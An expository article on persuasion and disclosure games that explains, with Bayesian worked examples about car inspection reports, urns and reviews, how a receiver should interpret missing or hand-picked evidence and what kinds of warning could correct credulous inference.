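# How people and language models interpret silence when evidence is selected, and whether a warning changes it

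## The question a receiver faces when evidence is missing

People often have to judge something from evidence that an interested party picked out for them. Someone selling a used car, for example, may have paid a mechanic to inspect it, and if the report came back clean, he will probably show it to buyers. A buyer who sees no report has to decide what that means. The seller may never have had the car inspected, may have lost the report, or may be withholding one that describes a cracked engine block.

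Economists call such situations persuasion games. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews the theory with examples such as a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime than some of its competitors. Even if all the figures are right, the customer has to wonder about the competitors missing from the chart.

The sender holds evidence and chooses what to show. The receiver sees only what the sender shows, and must judge or act on it. Receivers can be shoppers, investors, jurors, or language models asked to weigh a set of documents. Silence here means the absence of an item the sender could have held, whether the sender said nothing at all or left out a part.

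The evidence in these games is verifiable, so the sender can withhold it but cannot fake it. Real markets only approximate this. A column on the economics site VoxEU gives the example of a restaurant with a hygiene grade of B, which could publish the grade, lie at serious risk of getting caught, or say nothing. Verifiability rules out lying but rarely prevents omission, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes.

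### Bayes' rule applied to silence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. To apply it to missing evidence, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, treated silence as an outcome in its own right, alongside good evidence and bad evidence. For the car, the rule in odds form is:

posterior odds that the car is sound = prior odds × P(silence if sound) / P(silence if faulty)

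The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, silence should not change the buyer's belief. The belief should fall if the ratio is below 1 and rise if it is above 1.

Suppose 80 of every 100 cars on sale are sound and 20 are faulty, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. Every seller has had their car inspected, and inspections are always right. Some reports then go missing by accident, equally often for sound and faulty cars. Sellers show every good report they still have. The table gives the buyer's correct belief about a car without a report.

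| Reports lost by accident | What sellers do with a surviving bad report | Silent sellers, sound / faulty | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a silent seller's car is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Show it | 40 / 10 | 1 | 80% |
| Half | Hide it | 40 / 20 | 1/2 | 67% |
| One in ten | Hide it | 8 / 20 | 1/10 | 29% |
| None | Hide it | 0 / 20 | 0 | 0% |

When accident is the only reason for silence, the buyer should stay at 80%. This is neutral inference. Once sellers hide bad reports she should lower her estimate, which is adverse inference, but the size of the drop varies enormously with how many reports get lost. If half do, a car without a report is still twice as likely to be sound as faulty. Only when no report ever goes missing should she draw the worst-case inference and treat silence as proof of a fault. (That extreme case is the starting point for unraveling, the argument that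 worst-case inference pushes every sender with better than the worst news to disclose.)

Let *r* be the share of sellers who hold a report, *g* the rate at which they withhold good ones and *b* the rate at which they withhold bad ones. Then P(silence if sound) is 1 − *r* + *rg*, and P(silence if faulty) is 1 − *r* + *rb*. The two are equal exactly when nobody holds a report or when *g* = *b*. If some sellers hold reports and withhold the bad ones more often, adverse inference is correct. The algebra assumes that sellers of sound and faulty cars are equally likely to hold a report. Sellers who avoid the mechanic because they suspect a fault also make silence more likely if the car is faulty, even though they have no report to withhold.

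A buyer who misinterprets missing reports makes systematic errors. Suppose 80 of 100 cars are sound, half the reports get lost, and sellers hide the bad ones. If she treats a missing report as no evidence either way, she is certain that the 40 cars with clean reports are sound and gives each of the other 60 an 80% chance. She therefore expects 88 sound cars, 8 more than there are.

Statisticians use another form of the condition for neutral inference, because surveys and trials lose data too. Under Donald Rubin's 1976 definition, reproduced in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013), data are "missing at random" when the probability of the gaps that occurred, given the visible data, is the same for all possible values of the missing data. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) describes this as the weakest simple condition under which an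 analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps and still draw correct inferences. The visible data matter because they can account for a link between silence and faults. If owners of old cars lose more paperwork, and old cars have more faults, silence and faults will go together across the whole market. But the buyer can see how old a car is, and among cars of the same age a missing report may be no further evidence of a fault. Seaman and colleagues also stress that the definition concerns a hypothesised model of how data go missing, which need not be the true process. The buyer's neutral inference is likewise only as good as her idea of why sellers stay silent.

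### What the sender knows and wants

Outside worked examples, the receiver isn't given a likelihood ratio and has to estimate it from what she knows about the sender. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) contrasts two cases. The first is Bertrand Russell's imagined china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for anyone on Earth to detect. Nobody would have evidence against the teapot whether or not it existed, so the ratio is 1. The second is a person who says nothing when their partner accuses them of an affair. If they are at least somewhat reluctant to lie, they are more likely to deny the charge when it is false, so their silence is some evidence of guilt.

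In the model Young and colleagues propose, a biased source who believes something inconvenient will lie if accuracy matters little in the setting and stay silent if it matters a lot. Silence is therefore more informative where a source has more to lose by lying. The extreme case is verifiable evidence, which a source can withhold but not falsify. Silence is less informative when it may come from a source who simply doesn't know, and who then has an innocent reason to say nothing.

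They tested this on 325 British participants, who read about a politician ignoring a question on whether a tax reform had worked. When the politician would have liked to say yes, participants took the silence as a sign that the reform had not worked. Their beliefs shifted more if the politician was the finance minister rather than a junior member, and if the question was asked in Parliament, where lying was illegal, rather than in the street. Using prior beliefs collected from a separate group, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in average answers across the eight scenarios. Eight averages are fairly easy to fit, though, and a second study, on workplace misconduct, had less clear results. When the silent colleague was an enemy of the accused, participants drew stronger conclusions if the colleague rarely saw him at work than if the two worked together every day, the reverse of the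 prediction.

Harris and colleagues also found that people take into account what the source knows. They showed 95 Cardiff undergraduates an application to study mathematics at university, with a reference that praised the applicant only for being punctual and trying to look smart. This praise lowered ratings of whether he should get a place when it came from his maths teacher, but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. The teacher would have known if he was good at maths and would presumably have said so. When the teacher had already praised his mathematics, the remark about punctuality raised the ratings, since the letter no longer left out his ability.

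### Concealment and selection

So far the sender has had one report to show or hide, but many senders have more evidence than they have room to show. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) models a sender who holds *N* items and can show at most *K* of them. If *N* equals *K*, the sender can only conceal, meaning show fewer items than the space allows. If *N* is much larger than *K*, the sender can select, filling all the space with the most favorable items. A newspaper with a fixed number of columns can slant its coverage of a candidate this way while printing only true stories.

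A receiver can see a gap when evidence is concealed but may not see one when it is selected, so she reasons differently in the two cases. In the equilibrium that Farina and colleagues study, she treats an empty slot as the worst possible item. When every slot is full, she assumes only that the items left out are no better than the worst one shown.

The amount of evidence a sender chose from can matter more than the evidence the sender shows. Suppose 70% of customers review a good product favorably and 30% review a bad one favorably, and the receiver initially thinks the product is equally likely to be good or bad. One favorable review from a randomly chosen customer raises her estimate that it is good to 70%. Now suppose the seller has ten reviews and shows a favorable one if he has any. He will almost always have one if the product is good, but he will also have one about 97% of the time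 if it is bad, so the same review should raise her estimate only to about 51%.

Missing evidence can still mislead a receiver who hears from both sides. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a fifth of all observations equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and presents 9s, an opponent presents an equal number of 4s, and a receiver who averages what she sees gets 6.5. Every item is true, but her estimate is wrong because of selection neglect, the failure to correct for how the visible evidence was chosen.

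A receiver who reasons like this is credulous, or naive. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) defines the naive belief as what the receiver would think if she believed the sender had disclosed the outcome of every experiment he ran. A skeptical receiver allows for the sender's motive and his choice of evidence, so her belief can differ from the naive one. The paper's main example is drug testing, where companies must register some trials in advance but can run others after approval. Merck delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. A doctor reading a favorable trial of some other drug may not know how many more trials the company ran.

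### Noticing, inferring, and inferring the right amount

A buyer who sees no report has to notice that one could exist, infer something from its absence, and decide how much to infer. People can fail at any of these steps, and the failures call for different remedies.

In a series of experiments, people were much too forgiving of sellers who deliberately withheld information, according to a summary of Harvard Business Review's *Missing Product Information Doesn’t Bother Consumers as Much as It Should*. They may overlook the gap, and even if they notice it, they may not suspect that the seller has something to hide unless the nondisclosure is strongly flagged. The studies of silence above differ in whether participants had to notice the omission themselves. Young and colleagues told participants that the politician had ignored the question, whereas the students reading the reference letter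 had to spot that it left out mathematics.

Noticing that evidence is missing doesn't guarantee caution either. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) argue in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that consumers who detect an omission often fill it with a guess, which then feels like knowledge and makes them more confident. A buyer might notice that the report is missing, see that the car looks well kept, and conclude that the report would have been fine.

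To draw an adverse inference, a receiver has to anticipate that senders with bad news will keep quiet, and then work out what that implies about a sender who has kept quiet. In the experiments described on VoxEU, people had trouble with both.

The right amount of skepticism depends on the situation, as the table of car sellers shows. Where half the reports get lost and sellers hide the bad ones, a car without a report has a 67% chance of being sound. A buyer who says 75% has drawn an adverse inference, but too weak a one. A buyer who says 0% is too skeptical and will turn down many sound cars, although 0% would be correct in a market where no report ever gets lost. More skepticism therefore helps only receivers who have too little of it. That does seem to be the usual problem in the laboratory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, concluded that many receivers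 are insufficiently skeptical without repeated feedback.

A final estimate alone doesn't show where a buyer's reasoning went wrong. If she answers 80%, she may not have noticed that evidence was missing, or she may have noticed and assumed it was missing by accident. If accident was the only cause, her answer is correct. Researchers can distinguish these cases by also asking what she noticed and how she thinks sellers behave.

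### What a warning might contain

A warning is any message to the receiver that evidence may have been selected. Warnings differ in which part of her problem they solve.

- The bare possibility ("you may not be seeing everything"). This can help a receiver who had overlooked the gap. One who had already seen it learns almost nothing, and neither has any guidance on how far to adjust.
- The motive ("the seller gains if you think the car is sound"). This settles the direction of the inference, since a sender who wants a high estimate will tend to hold back bad news. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, include knowledge of the parties' preferences among the conditions under which a sophisticated decision maker may get all the relevant information even without competition between them. But a motive gives no clue to how many reports get lost.
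- The fact of withholding ("this seller has a report and is not showing it"). This eliminates accident as an explanation. In the market where half the reports get lost and sellers hide only bad ones, it should take the buyer from 67% all the way to 0%.
- The selection rule ("sellers show good reports and hide bad ones", or "this is the best review he had"). In its fullest form, with rates of disclosure for each level of quality, it supplies both halves of the likelihood ratio and leaves the receiver with only the arithmetic.
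- The pool size ("he had ten reviews to choose from"). This is worth little without the selection rule. A favorable review picked at random from ten still justifies 70%, while one picked because it was favorable justifies about 51%. Dai and colleagues show that knowing the limit of the pool can also help an honest sender: if the receiver knows the maximum number of further experiments he could have run, he can run that many and disclose them all, which proves that he hid nothing.

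These warnings are different treatments, so a result for one doesn't show that the others would have the same effect. The VoxEU column reports that receivers guessed better after learning what fraction of senders had disclosed at each quality level. That is a selection-rule warning that includes the disclosure rates, so its success is weak evidence that a general reminder to be careful would work. A failed warning is also hard to interpret without knowing its wording. If a motive warning changes nothing, the receivers may have ignored it, or they may have already known the motive and lacked only the disclosure rates.

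## What theory says silence and selected evidence mean

The table for the car market above listed which reports sellers hide. Real sellers choose what to hide, partly by guessing how buyers will react to a missing report, and buyers react by guessing what sellers hide. Because each guess depends on the other, game theorists look for an equilibrium, in which the sender's strategy is the best he can do given the receiver's beliefs, and her beliefs are accurate given his strategy. When the sender can show everything he has, what the receiver should infer from silence depends mostly on how sure she is that he has something to show.

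### Unraveling

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The sender knows the number and can prove it for free. The receiver knows he can prove it, and pays whatever she expects the quality to be. If every sender stays silent, the receiver pays 3, the average, so senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show it. Once they do, only senders with a 1, a 2 or a 3 stay silent. The receiver then pays a silent sender 2, so the sender with a 3 would do better to show it too.

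| Who is still silent | What the receiver pays after silence | Who would gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

A sender with the worst quality, 1, gets 1 whether or not he discloses. Every other sender discloses, so the receiver should treat silence as proof of the worst quality. The rows of the table are steps in an argument, not rounds of play, so both sides can work through them all before the sender discloses anything.

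Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made the argument with the example of a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be as vague as he likes but may not lie. If he says a box holds at least six apples, the buyer should conclude it holds exactly six, because if it held seven he would have said at least seven. If he says nothing, she should conclude the box is empty. Grossman stressed that buyers need no experience with the seller, since they can work this out from his incentives. He was interested in laws that force sellers to disclose. Where unraveling holds, such a law gives buyers nothing that a ban on lying doesn't already give them, even if the seller is a monopolist who will never see them again.

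Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman with any number of pieces of data. He considered all the senders together. Any sender could disclose everything and have the buyer value his product correctly, so in equilibrium no sender gets too low a valuation. A buyer who follows Bayes' rule is right on average, so if no valuation is too low, none is too high. The senders with a 1 and a 2 therefore can't both stay silent, because each would get 1.5, which is too low for the one with a 2.

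This reasoning rests on several assumptions.

- The sender certainly has the evidence, and the receiver knows it. Milgrom assumed that the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", so she always detects withholding.
- The evidence is verifiable, and checking it costs the receiver nothing. Grossman's diamond seller can guarantee a weight, but a doctor has no cheap way to prove that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world.
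- Disclosure costs the sender nothing.
- The receiver knows which way the sender wants to push her. A homeowner wants a high valuation of his house when he is selling it and a low one when he is disputing his property tax. If she doesn't know which he is doing, a missing valuation could be either high or low.
- The receiver follows the reasoning, and the sender expects her to. With enough naive receivers, hiding bad evidence pays even when everyone knows it exists.

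Disclosure is often not free. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) points out that a drinks company may give away a secret recipe by disclosing its ingredients. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the general condition that a sender at the borderline gains exactly as much from disclosing, after paying the cost, as from staying silent. Suppose quality can be anything between 0 and 1, all values equally likely, and disclosure costs 0.1. A sender at the borderline *T* nets *T* − 0.1 by disclosing. If he stays silent, the receiver gives him the average of everything below the borderline, which is *T*/2. These are equal at *T* = 0.2, so the receiver should value a silent sender's product at 0.1, instead of at 0 as when disclosure is free. If disclosure costs 0.5 or more, not even the best sender gains by it, so the receiver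 should infer nothing about quality from silence.

### When the sender may have nothing to show

Company managers often have information, such as a forecast of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release it when they have no commercial secret to protect. In his model, a manager may not have the information, and one who doesn't can't prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analyzed the same situation. When a manager says nothing, investors can't tell whether he lacks the information or has bad news, and in equilibrium managers disclose only part of what they know.

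In the simplest version, quality is again uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the prior mean is 0.5. The sender has proof of the quality with probability *q*, and disclosure is free. Let *x* be the receiver's estimate of quality after silence. A sender with proof shows it if the quality is above *x*, hides it if the quality is below *x*, and is indifferent at *x*.

Silence can arise in two ways. With probability *qx* the sender has proof and hides it, in which case quality averages *x*/2. With probability 1 − *q* he has no proof, and quality averages 1/2. The receiver's estimate is the weighted average:

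*x* = [*qx* · *x*/2 + (1 − *q*) · 1/2] / [*qx* + (1 − *q*)]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

*qx*²/2 + (1 − *q*)*x* − (1 − *q*)/2 = 0

and the positive solution is *x* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)). Smith proves that the equilibrium is unique for other continuous distributions too, and that the threshold always lies below the prior mean.

| Chance that the sender has proof (*q*) | Correct estimate after silence (*x*) | Share of all senders who are silent | Share of silent senders who are hiding something |
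|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | – |

Adverse inference is therefore correct at every *q* above zero, but worst-case inference is correct only at 100%. When *q* is 50%, a receiver who draws a neutral inference and says 0.5 is too high by 0.09, while one who assumes the worst is too low by 0.41. Worst-case inference is more accurate than neutral inference only when *q* is above eight in nine, or about 89%. The correct estimate approaches zero slowly as *q* rises, because senders with nothing to show raise the average among those who stay silent. Even if only one sender in a hundred has nothing to show, such senders make up a tenth of the silent ones.

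There is also a limit to how skeptical a receiver can reasonably be. Suppose *q* is 50% and she is wrong about the sender's threshold. If she thinks he hides everything below 0.2, her estimate after silence should be 0.43, because she thinks few silent senders are hiding anything. If she thinks he hides everything below 0.8, it should be 0.46, because she thinks many of the senders who are hiding something have decent products. Both are higher than the equilibrium estimate of 0.41. Kartik and colleagues prove that the estimate is always lowest at the equilibrium threshold, and Smith credits Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) with showing that no other disclosure policy, threshold or not, would make it lower. So whatever policy she thinks the sender follows, a receiver in this example can justify an estimate below 0.41 only if she believes that he is more than 50% likely to have proof, or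 that the product was worse to begin with.

Because the estimate is at its minimum there, small changes in the sender's incentives barely affect it. If disclosing lowers his payoff by 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.41 to 0.52. If hiding lowers his payoff by 0.1 instead, the threshold falls to 0.32. Kartik and colleagues mention a real penalty for hiding, the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. With either change in payoff, the correct estimate after silence is about 0.42, almost the same as before. In this example, learning *q* helps the receiver far more than learning about moderate payoff changes of this kind.

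The costs of disclosing or hiding evidence matter more when the receiver hears from several senders. Kartik and colleagues show that if messages are free, each sender hides the same evidence he would hide if he were alone, as long as the senders' evidence is independent given the truth. If disclosure is costly, adding a second sender makes the first disclose less, even if the two want opposite things, and the receiver can end up worse off than with one sender. If hiding is costly, adding a second sender makes the first disclose more.

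A manager who stays silent at first may also disclose later. Suppose *q* is 50% and a manager knows that quality is 0.35. He stays silent because investors value a silent firm at 0.41. Then investors learn from another source that quality is at most 0.5. The correct estimate after silence drops to 0.21, so the manager now wants to show that quality is higher than that. Jung and Kwon noted that such a disclosure can reveal that the manager was withholding information before.

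In these models, chance determines who has evidence. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024), the sender instead chooses privately what to investigate. Both sides start with the same information, and the receiver sees neither what the sender investigated nor what he found. If he can prove at least some news that is better than the prior, unraveling returns in a limited form. The receiver interprets every message in the least favorable way and learns everything he discovered. He can still influence her, but only by choosing what not to find out, so she can be right that he is hiding nothing and still not know the truth.

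### Which beliefs justify more skepticism

With a single item of evidence, a higher *q* justifies more skepticism. With several items, it isn't obvious what it means to think the sender has "more". For example, a prosecutor might have DNA evidence, a witness, both or neither, and one juror might expect DNA evidence while another expects a witness.

Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, found the definition that works. Call the full set of items a sender holds his type. One type can imitate another if he can present the same evidence by leaving some of his own out, so a prosecutor with DNA and a witness can imitate one who has only the witness. Now take two prior beliefs, *f* and *g*. Belief *f* expects more evidence than *g* if, for every type *t* that can imitate a type *t′*,

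*f*(*t*) / *f*(*t′*) ≥ *g*(*t*) / *g*(*t′*)

The definition means that a type that could imitate another is more likely relative to the type it would imitate. It doesn't compare types that can't imitate each other, such as a prosecutor with only DNA evidence and one with only a witness.

Rappoport proves that if *f* expects more evidence than *g* in this sense, a receiver who holds *f* responds less favorably to every type of sender than one who holds *g*, whatever the receiver's preferences. Conversely, if the same types are possible under both beliefs and *f* leads to less favorable responses to every type for all receiver preferences, then *f* expects more evidence than *g*. The theorem applies to the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. The effect of raising *q* in the previous table is a special case.

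A juror who expects a prosecutor to have more evidence on average can still have less reason to suspect that he is holding some back. Suppose one juror thinks the prosecutor is equally likely to have no items, one item or two, while another puts the chances at 10%, 50% and 40%. The second juror expects more items on average, 1.3 against 1. But if the prosecutor presents one item, she has less reason to suspect that he has another, because she thinks he is less likely to have two items than one, while the first juror thinks both are equally likely.

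The definition also separates skepticism from pessimism, since it doesn't require more evidence to be better or worse for the sender. In one of Rappoport's examples, two witnesses each say they saw the defendant commit the same crime, but at times three hours apart. A prosecutor with one of these statements has a good case, but the court throws the case out if the prosecutor has both. Receivers who expect more evidence are still more skeptical here.

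Rappoport applies the theorem to jury selection. He cites research by Shelton, Kim and Barak (2009) on the "CSI effect", in which jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence. He argues that a rational juror would do this if she thought forensic evidence was widely available, and that prosecutors should prefer jurors who think it is scarce. The theorem also confirms that a strategic sender gains when the receiver thinks the sender is more likely to be the honest kind who always shows everything.

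### Showing the best items from a larger pool

In Farina and colleagues' experiment on selection, an urn is red or yellow with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls carry the letter A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. In the yellow urn the percentages are reversed, so 10% are A and 45% are D. The sender sees the color of the urn and draws *N* balls, putting each back before drawing the next. He can show the receiver up to *K* of them, and he wants the receiver to think the urn is red.

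Milgrom had already described such a game in 1981, in which a buyer can take in only *k* of a salesman's *N* observations. He showed that in one equilibrium the salesman always reports the *k* most favorable. There are other equilibria, but Farina and colleagues show that in their version this is the only one in which better-looking messages always get a better response.

Suppose the sender shows one ball and it is an A. If he drew only one ball, the A is 4.5 times as likely to come from the red urn as from the yellow, which makes the probability of red 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. If he drew *N* balls and shows the best, he can show an A unless all *N* draws failed to produce one. The probability of that is 0.55^*N* for the red urn and 0.9^*N* for the yellow, so

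P(red | A shown) = (1 − 0.55^*N*) / [(1 − 0.55^*N*) + (1 − 0.9^*N*)]

With ten balls, a sender with a red urn has an A 99.7% of the time and a sender with a yellow urn has one 65% of the time, so seeing an A raises the probability of red from 0.50 to only 0.60. With fifty balls, both senders almost always have an A, so the probability stays at 0.50. A credulous receiver says 0.82 in both cases.

The same method gives the correct beliefs after other messages.

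| Balls drawn | One ball shown: A | One ball shown: B | Three balls shown: all A |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as the sender shows | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.50 | Almost 0 | 0.53 |

A credulous receiver gives the answers in the top row whatever the size of the pool. Her most striking errors come after a B. A single randomly drawn B slightly favors red. But if the sender had ten balls and the best he can show is a B, he drew no A. With a red urn, that would happen only about once in 400 times, so the receiver should be 99% sure that the urn is yellow. A receiver who corrects for selection therefore gives an A less weight and counts a B as evidence against red.

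These two changes have opposite effects on how much the receiver learns. In what Farina and colleagues call the imitation effect, a bigger pool lets senders with yellow urns match what senders with red urns show more often, which makes the best messages less informative. In the revelation effect, a bigger pool makes it more informative when a sender still can't show anything good. They measure the net effect by the correlation between the urn's color and the receiver's guess, assuming that both sides play the equilibrium. When the sender shows one ball, the correlation is 0.48 with a pool of one, 0.45 with ten and 0.05 with fifty. When he shows three, it rises from 0.70 with a pool of three to 0.85 with ten, then falls to 0.24 with fifty.

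A receiver can learn more from hand-picked evidence than from a random sample of the same size. Fishman and Hagerty (1990) studied a sender who reports one of several good-or-bad signals. They showed that having more signals to choose from can make the report either more or less informative, and they gave conditions under which the report eventually becomes worthless as the number of signals grows. Suppose half of all scientists are good and the rest are mediocre, and that 20% of a good scientist's papers are breakthroughs, against 2% of a mediocre one's. A committee reads one paper per scientist and guesses that the scientist is good if the paper is a breakthrough.

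- If it reads a randomly chosen paper, it judges 59% of scientists correctly.
- If each scientist submits the best of ten papers, it judges 85% correctly. Most good scientists have a breakthrough by then and most mediocre ones don't.
- If each submits the best of a hundred, it judges only 57% correctly, because 87% of the mediocre scientists have one too.

To correct for selection, the receiver has to ask how likely a bad sender with a pool of that size would be to have something this good. Rare kinds of evidence keep their value in much larger pools than common ones do. The result that selected evidence eventually becomes worthless depends on a best possible item existing, which even a bad sender will find with enough draws. Farina and colleagues note that Di Tillio and co-authors (2021) studied evidence that can take a continuous range of values and found conditions under which a larger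 pool always makes the selected items more informative.

### When the receiver doesn't know the size of the pool

All these calculations assume that the receiver knows *N*, but in practice she often doesn't. Milgrom suggested treating the amount of evidence as random and unverifiable but did not explore the idea. Farina and colleagues consider a simple case in which the sender shows one good-or-bad signal and only he knows how many he had. Their main predictions about larger pools still hold in that case.

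When the receiver doesn't know how many balls the sender drew, seeing an A should make her suspect that he drew many. Suppose that before seeing the A, she thinks it equally likely that he drew one ball or fifty. A sender with fifty balls almost always has an A to show, whereas a sender with one ball does only 27.5% of the time. After seeing the A, she should therefore think it 78% likely that he drew fifty. This makes the correct answer 0.57, rather than 0.66, the simple average of the answers for one ball (0.82) and fifty (0.50).

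*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) considers senders who have very large datasets and can delete any observations they like. They can show as much as they want, but the receiver doesn't know how much data they started with. The sender's best strategy is to delete observations until the rest looks like the complete dataset of a sender in a better position. In the earlier example, 70% of reviews are favorable if the product is good and 30% if it is bad. A seller of a bad product with 1,000 reviews can delete 571 of the 700 unfavorable ones. The remaining 429 reviews are 70% favorable, which is what an honest seller of a good product with 429 reviews would show.

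The receiver can see how many reviews remain after a seller deletes some. If she knows that no seller has more than 1,000 reviews, then 500 reviews of which 70% are favorable prove that the product is good, because no seller of a bad product has 350 favorable reviews. The honest seller with only 429 reviews cannot prove this. In Gao's equilibrium, senders who have good news but little data disclose everything and still suffer from the receiver's skepticism, while senders with bad news and plenty of data benefit. As the receiver becomes more certain of how much data senders have, the outcome approaches full revelation. If she knew that a seller showing 429 reviews had 1,000, she would notice that 571 were missing.

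Sometimes there is no upper limit on the amount of evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* models a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors. Investors don't know when this period began, so the manager can cut bad weeks off the start of his record, but he can't remove any from the middle. Each week's return is high or low, and the face value of a record depends only on the number of high weeks minus the number of low weeks. If two starting dates tie for the largest difference, the manager always goes back at least to the earlier one, even though this means showing more low weeks. Investors are less suspicious of the longer record because managers with shorter histories can't copy it. But however long the record is, investors can't rule out that he cut off some bad weeks before it starts, so some skepticism remains justified.

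## What a warning can change in theory

The receiver in the calculations so far knows how senders choose what to show, so she has no mistake for a warning to correct. A warning can help a receiver who lacks a relevant fact, such as how many sellers hold a report, or who is wrong about how the sender chose the evidence.

### The credulous receiver as a Bayesian

Formal models usually have the credulous receiver apply Bayes' rule correctly to a false account of the sender. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, write the rule for a listener who hears an utterance *u* and wants to know the state of the world *w*:

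P_L(*w* | *u*) ∝ P_S(*u* | *w*) × P(*w*)

P(*w*) is the listener's prior, and P_S(*u* | *w*) is how likely she thinks the speaker would be to say *u* if *w* were true. In the standard version, she assumes the speaker wants to inform her and tends to pick the words that bring her beliefs closest to the truth. If she assumes the speaker wants to persuade her instead, the same words should lead her to a different conclusion.

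Economists' models of credulity differ in what the receiver gets wrong. In Dai and colleagues' model, a naive receiver thinks that nothing is missing. In Cao and Sun's model, she can see that some items are missing, but believes that the choice of which items to show had nothing to do with their values or the truth. Cao and Sun show that if she also thinks the evidence is normally distributed around the truth, her best estimate is a weighted average of the items she sees and a fixed benchmark. Averaging the visible evidence is therefore correct for a random sample, and her only mistake is to believe that the items were chosen at random.

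A receiver who learns that more studies exist therefore keeps exactly the same estimate if she assumes that the others are missing by accident.

Cao and Sun also consider a receiver who fills each gap with the benchmark, giving it some fraction of the weight of a visible item. Suppose an advocate has ten studies, two with a result of 9 and eight with a result of 4, and shows only the 9s. The receiver's benchmark is 5, and she uses it only to fill gaps. If she ignores the gaps, her estimate is 9. If she fills them at half weight, it is 6.3, and at full weight, 5.8. The true average is 5. Even at full weight her estimate is too high, because the hidden results are worse than the benchmark she puts in their place. Cao and Sun say clearly that this procedure is not a correct inference from strategic silence. A receiver who knew that every result was a 9 or a 4, and that the advocate would show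 any 9 he had, would fill the gaps with 4s and reach the true average.

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, model partial credulity with a single number, χ. Their players predict correctly how often others take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. At χ = 0 a player makes no mistake, and at χ = 1 she sees no connection at all. Applied to silence, their result is that

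belief after silence = χ × prior belief + (1 − χ) × correct belief

In their example, a buyer can offer $1,000 for a car. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to either of them, or a good car, worth $3,000 to her and $2,000 to the seller. The seller will agree only if it is a lemon, so she should not make the offer. A fully cursed buyer ignores what his agreement implies and values the car at the average, $1,500. A buyer who is cursed to degree χ values it at $1,500 × χ, and buys if χ is above two thirds.

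A cursed buyer already knows how often sellers agree to sell, or how often they stay silent, so telling her that 40% of sellers show no report shouldn't help. She needs to know how the rate differs between good cars and bad ones. Eyster and Rabin suggest that full cursedness could persist among people who see how others behaved in the past but not how the deals turned out. They also suspect that people reason better about actions they observe than about actions they have to imagine. If so, a listing that says "the seller declined to provide a report" might help more than a blank space, although both convey the same fact to a buyer who knows that the seller has a report.

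Their formal definition requires every type of player to have the same options, so it doesn't cover disclosure games, where only a seller with a good report can show one. They handle these games by assuming that even a cursed receiver believes any proof she sees. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) later extended the approach to games with several stages.

### Who learns something from a warning

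In the car market where half the reports get lost and sellers hide the bad ones, a fully informed buyer thinks a silent seller's car is 67% likely to be sound. Suppose a website prints "sellers may be withholding inspection reports" on every listing. Her estimate should stay at 67%. She already knew that sellers withhold reports, and because the warning appears on sound and faulty cars alike, its likelihood ratio is 1.

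A warning about particular sellers is different, because the decision to issue it is evidence. Of the 60 silent sellers in that market, 40 have sound cars, 10 have faulty cars but lost their reports, and 10 are hiding bad reports. If the website catches half of the sellers hiding reports and flags only them, a flagged car is certainly faulty. That leaves 40 sound and 15 faulty cars without a flag, so even the fully informed buyer should raise her estimate that an unflagged car is sound from 67% to 73%.

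A receiver who is already a good Bayesian may still learn something from a general warning if she is uncertain how many senders have proof. Suppose quality is again uniform between 0 and 1, and she thinks it equally likely that 10% or 90% of senders have proof, whatever their quality. Only the average, 50%, matters for her estimate, so after silence she should estimate quality at 0.41. If a warning makes her nine times as confident in the higher figure as in the lower, the average rises to 82% and her estimate should fall to 0.30.

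Receivers may become more skeptical after a warning because they were credulous before it, or because they had reasoned well but hadn't known that the sender was likely to have evidence. An experimenter can separate these explanations by first telling receivers how often senders have evidence and which items they show. A reminder that adds nothing to those facts should then have no effect on a Bayesian who has understood them, so any effect suggests a failure of attention or reasoning.

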